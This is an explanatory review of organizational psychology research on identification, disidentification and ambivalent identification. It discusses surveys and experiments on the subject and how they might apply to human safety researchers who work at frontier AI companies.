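# Ambivalent identification and disidentification among AI lab safety researchers

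## What it means to define oneself with or against an employer

Organizational identification means defining oneself partly by membership of an organization, so that its successes and failures feel like one's own. Disidentification means defining oneself against an organization, and ambivalent identification means both identifying and disidentifying with the same organization. These terms come from organizational psychology, the study of how people think, feel and behave at work.

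These ideas seem to fit some safety researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI systems. Some of these researchers feel they belong to the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and writers, inside and outside companies, who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI) but distrust the people who run their own company. Others have resigned and become public critics of the company they left. The concepts may not describe them, though, because no published study appears to have given the psychologists' questionnaires to staff at an AI lab. The theory comes from other workplaces and, in the case of disidentification, from Americans' views of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights organization.

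### Identifying with an organization

According to social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, people draw part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to. The textbook chapter *Social identity theory* gives the example of a Barcelona supporter who feels depressed after the team loses.

Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social Identity Theory and the Organization*, brought the theory into the study of work. They described social identification as a perception of oneness with a group. They argued that earlier writers had confused identification with commitment, emotional reactions and behaviour, which were better treated as its causes or results. Identification in their sense is part of a person's answer to the question "who am I?" and does not imply that the person enjoys the job.

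Ashforth and Mael's definition was mostly about thinking, and later writers have restored some of the emphasis on feeling. In *Identification in Organizations*, Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008) reduce the core to three statements a member could make about group A: I am A, I value A, I feel something about A. Around this core they place the group's values, goals and beliefs, which a member usually but not always adopts. They place behaviour last, as a probable result of identification, because a strongly identified employee may still act otherwise under pressure from a manager, out of a competing loyalty or to make a good impression. Johnson, Morgeson and Hekman, in *Cognitive and Affective Identification*, go further and argue that researchers should measure thinking and feeling separately. Looking back after 35 years in *Back to the Future*, Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now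 give less space to cognition and more to emotion.

Identifying with an employer can bring unpleasant emotions. Ashforth and colleagues cite research on the Port Authority, whose staff felt anger, frustration and disappointment when the media attacked its image as a humane organization. People with no stake in the organization would have been indifferent. So an employee's shame at something her company did may be a sign of how strongly she identifies with it, rather than of distance from it.

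Being a member of an organisation does not necessarily mean identifying with it. *Us Versus Them* (Bhattacharya and Elsbach, 2002) treats membership as a behaviour and identification as a state of mind. In its mail survey about the National Rifle Association, 11 of the 21 members viewed the organisation neutrally.

### The four states

Researchers long treated identification as one scale running from low to high. In *Evidence toward an expanded model of organizational identification*, Kreiner and Ashforth (2004) tested a wider model that considers both how far a person defines herself by the organization and how far she defines herself against it. Because the two can vary separately, there are four possible states.

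- Identification: she says "we" when she talks about the hospital and takes a bad inspection report personally.
- Disidentification: she tells friends that she works for her patients and certainly not for "them". Being unlike the hospital is part of how she describes herself.
- Ambivalent identification: she is proud to be one of this hospital's nurses, and she also thinks of herself as an opponent of the way it treats people who cannot pay. Both are true of her on the same day.
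- Neutral identification: she does her shifts well and goes home. News about the hospital is news about a building where she happens to work.

In *Dis-identification in Organizations and Its Role in the Workplace*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2013) illustrate disidentification with a familiar remark, "I do not work for the organization, I work for my department". They also point out that an employee may be neutral because the organization once let her down and she decided to keep her distance.

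The same paper questions whether these are four separate states. It suggests that ambivalent identification seems to be two conflicting identities rather than a distinct state, and that a neutral person may never have started to identify. Becker and Tausch (2014) found the literature on disidentification hard to combine because researchers did not agree on what it is or how to assess it.

Ambivalent identification also has a definition problem. *Ambivalent identification as a moderator of the link between organizational identification and counterproductive work behaviors* (Ciampa et al., 2021) describes it in one place as mixed positive and negative feelings toward the firm, and in another as identifying and disidentifying at once. The first description probably fits nearly everyone who has held a job.

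The stricter reading of ambivalent identification, in which a person both identifies and disidentifies with her employer, concerns who she takes herself to be. It is the reading worth testing on lab staff, because the looser one would make the concept almost empty.

### Why disidentification is more than low identification

Elsbach and Bhattacharya (2001) worked out the standard definition in *Defining Who You Are By What You're Not*, from a qualitative study of how people related to the NRA followed by a large survey. It has two parts, and a person must meet both:

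1. She feels a separation between her own identity and the organization's identity.
2. She puts the organization in a negative category in relation to herself, such as "rival" or "enemy".

The neutral nurse meets neither condition. Her identity barely overlaps with the hospital's, but she has not actively separated the two, and she does not see the hospital as an enemy. She and the disidentified nurse could get the same low score on a questionnaire that measured only identification.

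People can also disidentify with an organization without identifying with its opponents. In *Negative Perception of NRA, Controversial Organizations Helps Many Maintain a Positive Identity* (2001), INFORMS's press release about the study, Elsbach gives the example of someone who feels no connection to any gun control group but sees himself as clearly separate from the NRA, and this separation is part of how he understands who he is.

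Identification and disidentification also have different motives. Bhattacharya and Elsbach argue that people identify with organizations mainly to improve how they see themselves, whereas disidentification can also protect an identity they already have. Sometimes indifference would threaten that identity. A pacifist who takes a job at an arms manufacturer, for example, would find it hard to have no view of what working there means for her.

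People can strongly oppose an organization without disidentifying from it. Elsbach told HealthDay, in *I've Gotta Be Me by Hating You*, that people who knew something about the NRA often opposed its views without disidentifying, because they had a more complex understanding of it. Those who did disidentify tended to have no experience of the organization and to rely on a stereotype. Employees know their organization from the inside, which is a reason for caution in applying the idea to them. If the pattern held at AI companies, staff would disidentify less readily than outsiders with the same opinions. But it might not hold, because Elsbach and Bhattacharya also found that people disidentify to escape an organization's bad reputation, and employees have much more to fear from that reputation than the public does.

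### Commitment, dissatisfaction and distrust

People most often confuse identification with commitment, which Ashforth and colleagues describe as a positive attitude toward an organization that remains separate from the self. A committed engineer could move to a competitor with similar goals and become just as committed there, but an engineer who identified with her company would lose part of how she defines herself. The two concepts are hard to separate in practice. One well-known commitment questionnaire asks whether respondents feel as if the organization's problems are their own, which sounds a lot like identification.

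Job dissatisfaction is a judgement about what the job provides, such as pay, hours or interesting work. It can occur with any of the four states. An employee who identifies with her employer may complain about her workload for years, and one who disidentifies may find the work fascinating and the salary excellent, a combination that is easy to imagine at an AI company.

Distrust of leadership means expecting leaders to act badly or break their word. It is a belief about other people, and a researcher can hold it without much emotion, as she might hold a low opinion of a supplier. One way to tell distrust from disidentification is to imagine that the leaders keep their promises. A researcher who only distrusted them should be relieved and change her mind. If she had built part of her identity on opposing them, she would find the good news harder to accept. Distrust may well lead to disidentification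 over time, but a researcher who reports distrust has not necessarily reached that point.

### What safety researchers can identify with

A safety researcher here means an employee whose job is to make AI systems safer or assess their dangers, rather than mainly to make them more capable. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Others study how models work internally or look for training methods that make them behave as their developers intend.

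Safety researchers at AI labs study the dangers of technology that their employer builds. The employer also supplies the salaries, computing power and access to unreleased models that make much of the research possible. A worrying test result may delay a product that colleagues have spent months on, and the company's leaders decide how to respond to the result. Internal auditors and company doctors face a similar tension, but a safety researcher may believe that her employer's main product could cause a catastrophe. She may also have joined because she thought the company would handle the danger better than its competitors.

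Such a person identifies with or against several things, which psychologists call targets of identification. The entries below are examples, not research findings.

| Target | Defining oneself with it | Defining oneself against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Feels its successes and scandals as her own | Sees herself as an opponent who happens to be on the payroll |
| Its leaders | Takes pride in being one of the chief executive's people | Describes herself by contrast with the chief executive |
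| The safety team | Says "we" and means the people she works with every day | Regards the team as window dressing and herself as an exception |
| The profession of AI research | Thinks of herself as a scientist first | Thinks the field is reckless and places herself outside it |
| The AI safety community | Judges her own career by its standards | Sees it as a clique and makes a point of not belonging |

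Ashforth and colleagues give practical reasons for treating targets of identification separately. People distinguish between them when they answer questionnaires, and loyalty to a target best predicts behaviour directed at that target. For instance, attachment to the company is a better predictor of intent to leave it than attachment to a workgroup is. People also tend to identify more with small, close groups than with large ones, although a very prestigious organization, or one under constant threat, can be an exception. A leading AI company is arguably both, so safety researchers may not always identify more with their team than with the company. *Extending the expanded model of organizational identification to occupations* applies the same four states to a person's line of work.

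Identification with a leader should be treated separately from identification with the organization. Sluss and Ashforth (2007), in *Relational Identity and Identification*, argue that people can define themselves through a working relationship, and that they judge the other person's role and personal qualities separately. For example, a subordinate may value the resources a manager provides but find the manager verbally abusive. They also suggest that identification with a leader can spread to the organization when the leader seems to exemplify it. Hostility could spread the same way, and a company with a famous chief executive would be a good place to look for this.

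### When belonging and distrust become ambivalence

The researcher described earlier, who belongs to the AI safety community and distrusts her company's leaders, does not yet identify ambivalently with the company. She identifies with the community, and her distrust is only a belief about the leaders. She may be entirely neutral towards the company itself.

A researcher is ambivalent if she both identifies and disidentifies with the company. She might feel stung when outsiders attack it and take some pride in introducing herself as one of its researchers, yet also see herself as an adversary of what it has become. Under the definition, identification and disidentification can concern different aspects of the organization, so identifying with its safety team while disidentifying with its leadership would qualify. Identifying with the wider community would not count as identifying with the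 company, because most of that community lies outside it. Field researchers have described a related pattern in other institutions, called split identification, in which members stay loyal to an institution's ideals but disidentify with the organization that runs it.

Some researchers may see their company as the safety community's own project, a way to achieve the community's aims from within the industry. Sluss and Ashforth note that loyalty to a smaller group can extend to a larger one that people see as a means of advancing the smaller group's aims. Loyalty to the safety community could similarly extend to the company, which would make a later disappointment with the company much more personal.

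A simpler possibility is that a researcher identifies with both her company and the safety community, but they want different things from her. Ashforth and colleagues call this an identity conflict. It doesn't require any disidentification, and it becomes a problem when the clash is open, serious, and between two identities she cares about. This may be a better description of some lab staff.

These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, because the evidence from AI labs consists mostly of public statements, such as interviews, posts, open letters and resignation notes, rather than answers to a psychologist's questions. When a researcher writes that she has lost trust in her company's leaders, she reports a belief, and readers cannot tell from that alone whether she also defines herself against the company. Her lawyers, job prospects and intended audience may also have influenced what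 she wrote and her decision to publish it. Silence is equally hard to interpret, because employees may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear. Better signs would be whether she still says "we", whether the company's failures embarrass her, and whether she describes the company as an opponent or only as mistaken.

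## Surveys that measure the four states

Psychologists can measure identification with surveys instead of inferring it from interviews and resignation notes. They ask people how strongly they agree with each statement in a list, then average the answers into a score. So far they have given these surveys to members of the public, students and employees of ordinary organizations, but apparently not to staff at AI labs.

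### Public attitudes to the NRA

Elsbach and Bhattacharya began with focus groups at Emory University in Atlanta. Participants talked about the NRA more than any other organization, and some found it alien. "I can't even comprehend what they're thinking," one said, as quoted by INFORMS. Bhattacharya and Elsbach report that many participants agreed they would find it difficult to disidentify with the NRA if they knew it funded rape crisis centres or shelters for battered women. This fits Elsbach's view that disidentification tends to rest on a stereotype.

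The researchers then mailed a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen households, with a dollar as an incentive. The post office delivered 962 questionnaires, and 531 came back. The researchers dropped 126 people who said they were not at all familiar with the NRA, which left 405 usable replies. The 2001 and 2002 papers both use 405 replies from people with the same mix of sexes, ages and occupations, so they are almost certainly two analyses of one survey.

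Respondents rated three statements about identification and three about disidentification on a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement. The two sets mirror each other:

| Statement | Identification | Disidentification |
|---|---|---|
| "The NRA's … are my successes" | successes | failures |
| "When someone praises the NRA, it feels like a personal …" | compliment | insult |
| "When someone criticizes the NRA, it feels like a personal …" | insult | compliment |

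Bhattacharya and Elsbach counted anyone who averaged above 3 on the identification statements as an identifier, and anyone who averaged above 3 on the disidentification statements as a disidentifier. Everyone else went into the neutral group. This produced 55 identifiers, 57 disidentifiers and 293 neutral respondents. (One passage of the paper gives 50 disidentifiers, but its tables use 57.)

Nobody scored above 3 on both sets, perhaps because nobody in the sample was torn about the NRA. But the wording also makes this result hard to avoid, because a person would have to agree that praise of the NRA felt like both a compliment and an insult. An ambivalent person might instead choose the middle of both scales, and the cut-off would then classify her as neutral, along with people who had hardly thought about the NRA. The survey is therefore good evidence that some people disidentify, but it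 provides almost no evidence about ambivalent identification.

The other questions used the same five-point scale. The group averages were:

| | Identifiers | Disidentifiers | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own values affected view of the NRA | 4.08 | 4.50 | 3.88 |
| Its reputation affected view | 3.04 | 3.30 | 2.77 |
| Personal experience affected view | 3.41 | 2.66 | 2.88 |
| Public discourse (had spoken publicly about it) | 3.56 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
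| Action (had volunteered, donated or joined a group) | 2.84 | 2.10 | 2.01 |

Disidentifiers had the lowest score for personal experience, which Bhattacharya and Elsbach took as a sign that people disidentify when they lack first-hand contact. But respondents reported whether their own experiences, or those of a friend or relative, had affected their perceptions of the NRA, not how much experience they had. A person with plenty of uneventful contact could truthfully say no. The gap between disidentifiers and identifiers is clear, but the gap between disidentifiers and neutral respondents is only 0.22 points and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. These problems weaken the case for expecting employees, who have a great deal of first-hand contact, to disidentify less readily than outsiders.

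Identifiers and disidentifiers engaged in public discourse about equally, and both did so much more than the neutral group. Identifiers took more action than everyone else, even when the researchers excluded NRA members, who had by definition joined an organization. Disidentifiers took about as much action as the neutral group, and the difference of 0.09 points is smaller than its standard error.

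This seems to contradict the earlier paper, *Defining Who You Are By What You're Not*, which concluded that disidentification can lead people to take action. But that paper counted voicing an opinion as action, along with volunteer work, while the 2002 analysis scored speaking separately. The two papers agree if speech counts as action; otherwise, the survey gives little support to the claim that disidentifiers act. Some focus-group participants had told the researchers that they were likely to donate to the NRA's opponents or boycott companies that supported it, but they were only predicting their behavior, and the questionnaire left boycotts out.

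Opportunity may also explain part of the difference. Supporters of the NRA could join a large organization with local activities, while opponents had to find another group they liked enough to join. Only six of the disidentifiers belonged to an organization that opposed the NRA. Bhattacharya and Elsbach had expected the amount of action to depend on how easy it was to act and on the size of each side.

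The five variables together were also poor at sorting individuals. A statistical model using all five put 76.3% of respondents in the right group, but calling everyone neutral would have been right for 72%. The averages describe group tendencies and can't determine whether a particular critic disidentifies.

For questions about employees, the biggest limitation is that every disidentifier was an outsider. All 21 NRA members in the sample either identified with the organization or viewed it neutrally. This is expected in a voluntary association, because a member who came to see it as an enemy could let her membership lapse. An employee who felt the same way may stay for the salary, the research or the hope of changing something. She also risks more by speaking than a householder in Atlanta did, so the finding that disidentifiers talk freely may not apply to current employees.

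### Surveys of employees

Kreiner and Ashforth surveyed 330 employed adults and scored each respondent on a separate scale for each of the four states, so the same person could score high on both identification and ambivalence. The NRA analysis instead put each person in one group.

Each scale has six statements. Typical ones, as later researchers quote them, are:

- Identification: "This organization's successes are my successes."
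- Disidentification: "I am embarrassed to be part of this organization."
- Ambivalent identification: "I have contradictory feelings about this organization."
- Neutral identification: "I give little thought to the concerns of this organization."

Kreiner and Ashforth used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the four states were distinct. In this method, the researcher decides in advance which survey statements belong together, then calculates how well the pattern of answers fits that grouping. If a simpler grouping fits just as well, such as one that merges ambivalence with disidentification, there is no reason to keep the two separate. Kreiner and Ashforth concluded that the four scales were distinguishable, although they described the study as exploratory.

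They also looked for characteristics of the person, the job and the organization that went with each state. Three of them predicted ambivalent identification, according to *Validating Kreiner and Ashforth's Organizational Identification Measure in an Engineering Context* (Mullins, End and Carlin, 2010): role conflict, where the job makes demands that an employee cannot satisfy together; incongruence in the organization's identity, where the organization seems to stand for incompatible things; and breach of the psychological contract, where an employee believes the organization has broken its promises to her. Other researchers have linked such breaches to disidentification as well, and suggest that employees take a broken promise as evidence that the organization does not care about them.

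All three conditions are easy to imagine at an AI company. A safety researcher may have to find problems with a model and also help release it on time. Her employer may present itself as both a cautious scientific institution and a fast-growing business. It may have made public commitments that she relied on when she accepted the job. These possibilities suggest which questions a survey of lab staff should include, but they don't show that the staff are ambivalent.

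Mullins and colleagues tested the scales on staff at an engineering company in the American Midwest, surveying 72 people in the first round and 42 of the same people four months later. Identification was high and disidentification was rare, with average disidentification scores between 1.18 and 1.62 out of 5 at the company's two sites. Between the rounds, the company announced that it was considering a change to the pension plan. At the older site, disidentification rose from 1.18 to 1.55 and neutral identification from 1.26 to 1.45, but ambivalence did not change significantly. None of the scores changed significantly at the newer site.

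Merely proposing to change a promised benefit might have this effect, which showed up as distance rather than mixed feelings. The result is suggestive at best, because only 19 people at the older site answered both times and there was no comparison group that had not heard the announcement.

The same study casts doubt on whether the four scales are as separate as Kreiner and Ashforth believed. Ambivalence and disidentification correlated at 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kreiner and Ashforth had also reported a strong correlation, but between disidentification and neutral identification. Those two correlated at only 0.34 in the engineering firm, so which scales overlap seems to depend on who takes the survey.

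Becker and Tausch (2014), in *When group memberships are negative*, raise another doubt, which is that some disidentification statements record emotions or opinions rather than disidentification itself. Their example of an opinion is the statement that the organization "does shameful things". An employee could agree with it as a matter of fact, and a loyal one might find it especially painful to admit. *Goodbye or Identify*, a study of downsizing, suggests that unfair job cuts could increase employees' agreement with this statement. An increase would show that staff thought worse of the company's conduct, but not that they had begun to define themselves against the company. Embarrassment does not establish disidentification either, because it can be a sign of identification. A safety researcher who distrusted her leaders but did not disidentify with the company could still score fairly high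 for disidentification on statements like these.

A survey of 228 employees of care homes for the elderly, mostly care assistants and nurses, illustrates why it may still be worth keeping several scores for each person. Staff who identified with their employer tended to report less exhaustion and less ego depletion, the feeling of having used up one's self-control. Both links were stronger among staff who scored low on disidentification or low on neutral identification. The link with exhaustion, but not the one with ego depletion, was also stronger among staff who scored low on ambivalence. If this is right, a high identification score means something different for an employee who also has mixed feelings, and a survey that measured only identification would miss the difference. Experiments have examined whether the same is true of behaviour.

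### Asking about ambivalence or calculating it

Kreiner and Ashforth measured ambivalence by asking people whether they had mixed feelings. Researchers have used their scale with other groups, including working college students in *Between Class and Career*, and a German version has only three statements. In *Ambivalent identification as a moderator of the link between organizational identification*, 198 employees completed the short version. A model that treated identification and ambivalence as separate fitted their answers clearly better than one that merged them, with a comparative fit index of 0.97 rather than 0.90 (1 is a perfect fit). The test did not include disidentification, so it cannot show whether ambivalence is distinct from disidentification.

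Direct questions are quick and capture whether a person feels torn, but only if she notices the feeling and admits it. A researcher who keeps her pride and her opposition separate may not feel torn. A question about "mixed feelings" also captures only the looser sense of ambivalence.

The alternative is to measure the positive and negative sides separately and calculate ambivalence from them. The psychologists Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) proposed a formula for doing this with attitudes:

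Ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the positive side and N the strength of the negative side. The first term is their average, so it is large when a person has strong reactions. The second term is the gap between them, and subtracting it lowers the score of anyone whose reactions are lopsided. For the stricter meaning of ambivalent identification, P is the identification score and N is the disidentification score.

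Ruth, a hypothetical safety researcher, scores 4 for identification with her company and 3 for disidentification, both on scales from 1 to 5. Her ambivalence is the average of the two scores minus the gap between them, or 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. Ambivalence can range from −1, for somebody with a 5 and a 1, to 5, for somebody with two 5s.

A neutral person, who scores 1 on both scales, gets an ambivalence score of 1. That is higher than a wholehearted identifier's score and the same as the score of someone with a 4 on one scale and a 2 on the other. Because the formula can give indifference and mild ambivalence the same score, researchers need to keep P and N as well as the result.

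The formula simplifies to one and a half times the smaller score minus half the larger one, so the smaller score has three times the weight. This helps explain the puzzling result from the engineering company, where nearly everyone identified more than they disidentified. In such a workforce, the formula predicts that ambivalence will rise with disidentification and fall with identification. Mullins and colleagues found this pattern, with correlations of 0.83 and −0.41. The high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the disidentification and ambivalence scales duplicate each other. A better test would survey a workplace where many people disidentify more than they identify. Among those people, ambivalence should rise with identification.

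No respondent in the NRA survey scored above 3 on both scales. Each person's lower score was therefore at most 3, so the rewritten formula could not give anyone an ambivalence score above 3 out of 5.

Even a good formula gives misleading results if it combines answers about different targets. Suppose Ruth has a colleague, Tom, who belongs to the same safety community and is just as hostile to the company's leaders, but is indifferent to the company itself. The table gives P and N for each target, followed by the ambivalence score.

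| Target | Ruth: P and N | Ruth: ambivalence | Tom: P and N | Tom: ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 4 and 3 | 2.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Its leaders | 1 and 5 | −1 | 1 and 5 | −1 |
| The AI safety community | 5 and 1 | −1 | 5 and 1 | −1 |
| All three pooled | 3.33 and 3 | 2.83 | 2.33 and 2.33 | 2.33 |

Tom is not ambivalent about anything. He is for the community, against the leaders and indifferent to the company. Yet pooling his answers gives him a score of 2.33, not far below Ruth's 2.83, because it treats his attachment to one target and his hostility to another as mixed feelings about a single target. A survey that pooled the scores would report both employees as ambivalent, though only Ruth fits the definition. If the chief executive changed, Tom might have little left to object to, while Ruth might still see herself as partly opposed to the company.

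Direct questions do not avoid the problem either. If somebody asked Tom whether he had mixed feelings about "this organization", he might think of the leaders, then of the colleagues he knows from the safety community, and say yes.

The remedy is to repeat the statements for each target, and researchers have already adapted them for other purposes. *Extending the expanded model of organizational identification to occupations* surveyed 251 customer service representatives at an Indian call centre, who distinguished all four states in relation to their occupation. Each state was associated with a different set of the ten possible predictors and five measures of adjustment. *The role of sample-specific stressors, social identification, stress mindset and resilience* changed the target to the family, with three statements for each of three states, and the answers within each scale were reasonably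 consistent. Rewriting the statements for a company's leaders would take more thought, because "we" sounds odd when applied to a chief executive rather than a team. An employee could still sensibly say whether she takes the chief executive's successes as her own.

Separate scores also let researchers tell whether problems come from having two loyalties or from a conflict between them. Ostermeier (2018) measured identification with an employer and identification with a profession in three studies across two industries. People who felt the two identities conflicted reported more exhaustion and distress and were more inclined to leave. Identifying with both was in itself associated with better outcomes. A safety researcher's loyalty to the wider community may therefore do her and her employer no harm until the company does something the community condemns.

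### Newer scales and reviews

Becker and Tausch built a scale to deal with the faults they saw in earlier ones. They asked students in Britain, and students and other adults in Germany, to name a group they belonged to but would rather distance themselves from. People named their social class, religion, sex, family and many other groups. The researchers removed everyone who could not think of one, which left 168 people in the first sample and 215 in the second. The resulting 11 statements measure three components of disidentification:

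- Detachment, which ranges from feeling estranged from the group to actively separating oneself from it.
- Dissatisfaction, which is unhappiness or regret about belonging.
- Dissimilarity, which is seeing oneself as unlike the other members.

Detachment and dissimilarity tended to go together, with correlations of 0.56 in Britain and 0.68 in Germany. Detachment was much more weakly correlated with dissatisfaction, at 0.29 and 0.17. This suggests that wishing one did not belong to a group is fairly separate from having mentally left it. The distinction would matter in any study of lab staff, because a researcher who says she regrets joining a company may still be strongly attached to it.

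Becker and Tausch then tested whether their scale could separate disidentification from indifference. They randomly assigned German students to think of a group they wanted to distance themselves from, a group they didn't care about, or a group they were glad to belong to. On an established identification scale, students in the first two conditions gave similar answers about solidarity, the group's importance to them and their resemblance to other members, but those who wanted distance were less satisfied with their membership. The same two conditions differed on all three components of the new scale.

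This experiment is the clearest evidence that low identification and disidentification are different. It also addresses a concern that Becker and Tausch raise about factor analysis. Positively and negatively worded statements often form separate clusters whatever they are about, so factor analysis alone could make disidentification look like a distinct state merely because of the wording. The result is less impressive because the students had just been told to think of a group from which they wanted distance, so they were likely to agree with statements about distance. Most of the groups were also social categories, which people don't apply to join or resign from as they do with an employer.

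The seven-statement scale in Noble's (2022) *The Development of a Unidimensional Measure of Organizational Dissociative Identity Disorder* measures how far employees see their own organization as having conflicting identities or goals. This perception resembles the incongruence that predicted ambivalence in Kreiner and Ashforth's survey. Noble linked it to trust in the organization through employees' judgements of its ability, benevolence and integrity. The scale would usefully complement the identification scales at an AI company that presents itself as both a safety project and a business, since an employee may see the organization as divided without feeling divided herself.

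Reviews of the literature cover the four states very unevenly. *Organisational identification*, an evidence review by CIPD, a British professional body for human resources, screened 100 studies and selected 17 relevant meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. These cover identification and its relation to outcomes at work. No comparable meta-analysis appears to exist for disidentification or ambivalent identification, so conclusions about them rest on individual surveys, several of them small.

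Part of the reason is that researchers still disagree about what disidentification is and how it works, as Mohamed, Jones and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Good, the Unconscious, and the Dynamic*, a symposium at the annual meeting of the Academy of Management. They also object that researchers have treated it mostly as a dysfunction by concentrating on boycotts, misconduct and even crime. Their own definition illustrates the disagreement. It requires a sense of separation from an organization, a role or a personal trait, but does not mention the rival or enemy that formed half of the 2001 definition, even though Elsbach contributed to both. One of their examples is not identifying as a smoker, but under the 2001 definition, a person who doesn't smoke and never thinks about it would be neutral.

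The definition used could considerably change the results of a survey of lab staff. Many safety researchers might say they are separate from their company's identity, in the sense that they think of themselves as scientists who happen to work there. Far fewer would probably call the company an enemy.

The symposium also criticizes researchers for rarely following disidentification over time. Most of these surveys appear to have questioned people only once and asked the same people about both the supposed cause and its effect. A single round of answers cannot establish whether a broken promise made an employee ambivalent, or whether she was already ambivalent and so more likely to see the promise as broken. A bad week at work could also worsen both answers. The engineering study did include a second round, but with very few people. This problem would be especially serious in a survey of safety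 researchers, because some may have joined with pride and turned against the company later, while others may have seen it as a rival when they accepted the job.

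## Experiments on mixed loyalty, dissent and criticism

Experiments can induce mixed loyalties in some participants, or ask them to imagine having them, and then compare them with other participants. This avoids the main weakness of one-off surveys, which can't easily separate cause from effect. Psychologists have run experiments on ambivalent employees, loyal dissenters and people who hear criticism. The participants were mostly students and ordinary employees, so applying the results to AI labs is an extrapolation.

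### Ambivalence and everyday conduct

In *Mixed feelings, mixed blessing?* (2016), Schuh, De Cremer and colleagues studied organizational citizenship behaviour, meaning helpful work beyond the job description, such as showing a new colleague how things are done. In an experiment with 199 employees, identification made people more willing to do such work, but this effect was significantly weaker when they were also ambivalent. A field survey of 564 employees from many organizations and industries showed the same pattern.

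In *Ambivalent Identification as a Moderator*, Ciampa, Schuh and colleagues (2021) used the same experimental design to study misconduct. They recruited American employees through an online marketplace and kept 228 after dropping incomplete or careless answers. Each participant imagined being a manager at a company called Duran Paints and read one of four randomly assigned descriptions. In two of them, the manager identified strongly with the company, taking praise of it as a personal compliment and seeing its successes as her own, and in the other two she did not. The descriptions also differed in whether she was ambivalent, feeling "torn between both loving and hating the company" and between pride and embarrassment at belonging to it, or never felt torn.

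Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether they might do seven things that harm an employer: arrive late, take long breaks, leave early, claim hours they had not worked, waste materials, leave a mess, or take materials home without permission. The averages were:

| | Never torn | Torn |
|---|---|---|
| Identified with the company | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| Did not identify with it | 2.55 | 2.44 |

Identification with the company lowered average expected misbehavior by 1.11 points (about 1.3 standard deviations) among participants who were not ambivalent, but by only 0.44 points (about 0.5 standard deviations) among those who were. Ambivalence removed part of the benefit of identification, though ambivalent identifiers still expected to misbehave less than people who did not identify with the company. Among people who did not identify, ambivalence made no significant difference.

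The 198 employees in the accompanying survey, most of them recruited through Facebook groups, answered questions about their own jobs. Among those with little ambivalence, each extra point of identification on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.15 points less misconduct on a five-point scale, but there was practically no relationship among those with high ambivalence. The interaction between identification and ambivalence explained an extra 3% of the variation in misconduct, so it would be of little use for predicting what a particular employee will do.

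Ciampa and colleagues offer two explanations, both consistent with their results. A torn employee may be less sure that the company is part of who she is, and so less motivated to protect it. Being torn may also leave her less energy to restrain herself.

The researchers kept the descriptions close to the questionnaire statements, so they induced only the looser kind of ambivalence. To check the descriptions, they asked participants whether the text described them as identifying with the company and having mixed feelings about it. Correct answers show that participants understood the text, but they may not have felt anything.

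Neither part of the study was about principled dissent. The measure covers petty misconduct, including minor theft, and the researchers deliberately left out sabotage and other openly illegal acts. Three further statements concerned colleagues, such as blaming someone else for one's own mistake, and their results were weaker. No statement asked whether the employee would object in a meeting, refuse an instruction or talk to a regulator. There is no reason to assume that the same state of mind produces padded timesheets and a memo against a product launch, though managers may dislike both equally.

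Some researchers have found that employees who identify strongly with their company are more willing to mislead people for its benefit, for instance by exaggerating what its products can do, but others have found no such link. Ciampa and colleagues suggest that ambivalence might weaken this tendency, though they did not test the idea. If they are right, a safety researcher who is torn about her employer might be slightly less reliable about keeping her hours but also less willing to play down a worrying test result.

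### Why loyal members dissent

An employee can criticize her company without being torn about it. Packer (2008), in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, chose a title that sounds like a description of ambivalent identification, but his normative conflict model concerns people who identify strongly. A norm here is any accepted way of doing things in a group, whether or not anyone has written it down. The model works as follows:

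1. A member compares the group's norms with a standard that she considers better. The standard may come from her own moral values, her profession or the practice of another group.
2. If she sees no important gap, strong identification leads her to conform.
3. If she sees a gap and believes that the norm harms the group, she experiences normative conflict. A strongly identified member will then tend to challenge the norm in order to change it, which Packer calls dissent.
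4. A weakly identified member who sees the same gap will tend to distance herself from the group, which he calls disengagement.

At an AI company, the norm might be to release AI systems after a few days of testing, and the better standard might come from the AI safety community. The model implies that the researchers who argue hardest against the short tests could be the ones who care most about the company, while those who care least keep quiet and look for other jobs.

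Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, report four studies that support the model. When people recalled past disagreements in their groups, strongly identified members tended to say they had spoken up for the group's sake. In another study, students thought about the harm that their university's pro-alcohol culture could do, and those who identified most with the university were the most willing to voice concerns about binge drinking to their fellow students. Students who voice such concerns may become briefly unpopular, which is a mild penalty.

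*Loyal rebels?* (Dahling and Gutworth, 2017) applied the model to workplaces, where dissenters can lose their jobs. It studied constructive deviance, which is rule-breaking that an employee intends to benefit the organization or the people it serves. For example, a waiter who accepts an expired gift certificate is being constructive if he does it to keep the restaurant from losing a regular customer, but destructive if he does it for a larger tip. A manager watching him cannot tell which motive he has.

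The researchers wrote ten statements to measure normative conflict and kept eight, such as "This organization could be so much better if it followed different rules or norms." They dropped two, about rules that are dangerous to follow and rules that encourage immoral or unethical behaviour, because these fitted the others less well and seemed to capture a more extreme kind of conflict. Dropping them makes statistical sense, but the remaining scale is mostly about waste and missed potential, so a survey of safety researchers would have to restore them.

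Dahling and Gutworth surveyed 102 students with jobs and found that identification was related to more constructive deviance only among those who saw a lot of normative conflict. They found the same pattern in a survey of 539 full-time employees, who were asked about rule-breaking a month after the other questions. Their coefficients imply that, among employees with fairly high normative conflict (one standard deviation above average), each extra point of identification on a seven-point scale went with about 0.14 points more rule-breaking on a five-point scale. Among employees with fairly low normative conflict, identification was unrelated to rule-breaking.

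Psychological discomfort accounted for the pattern. Employees who saw more normative conflict felt uneasy more often, and among uneasy employees, those who identified strongly broke more rules. But the effect was weak, as adding discomfort to the analysis explained only another 2% of the variation.

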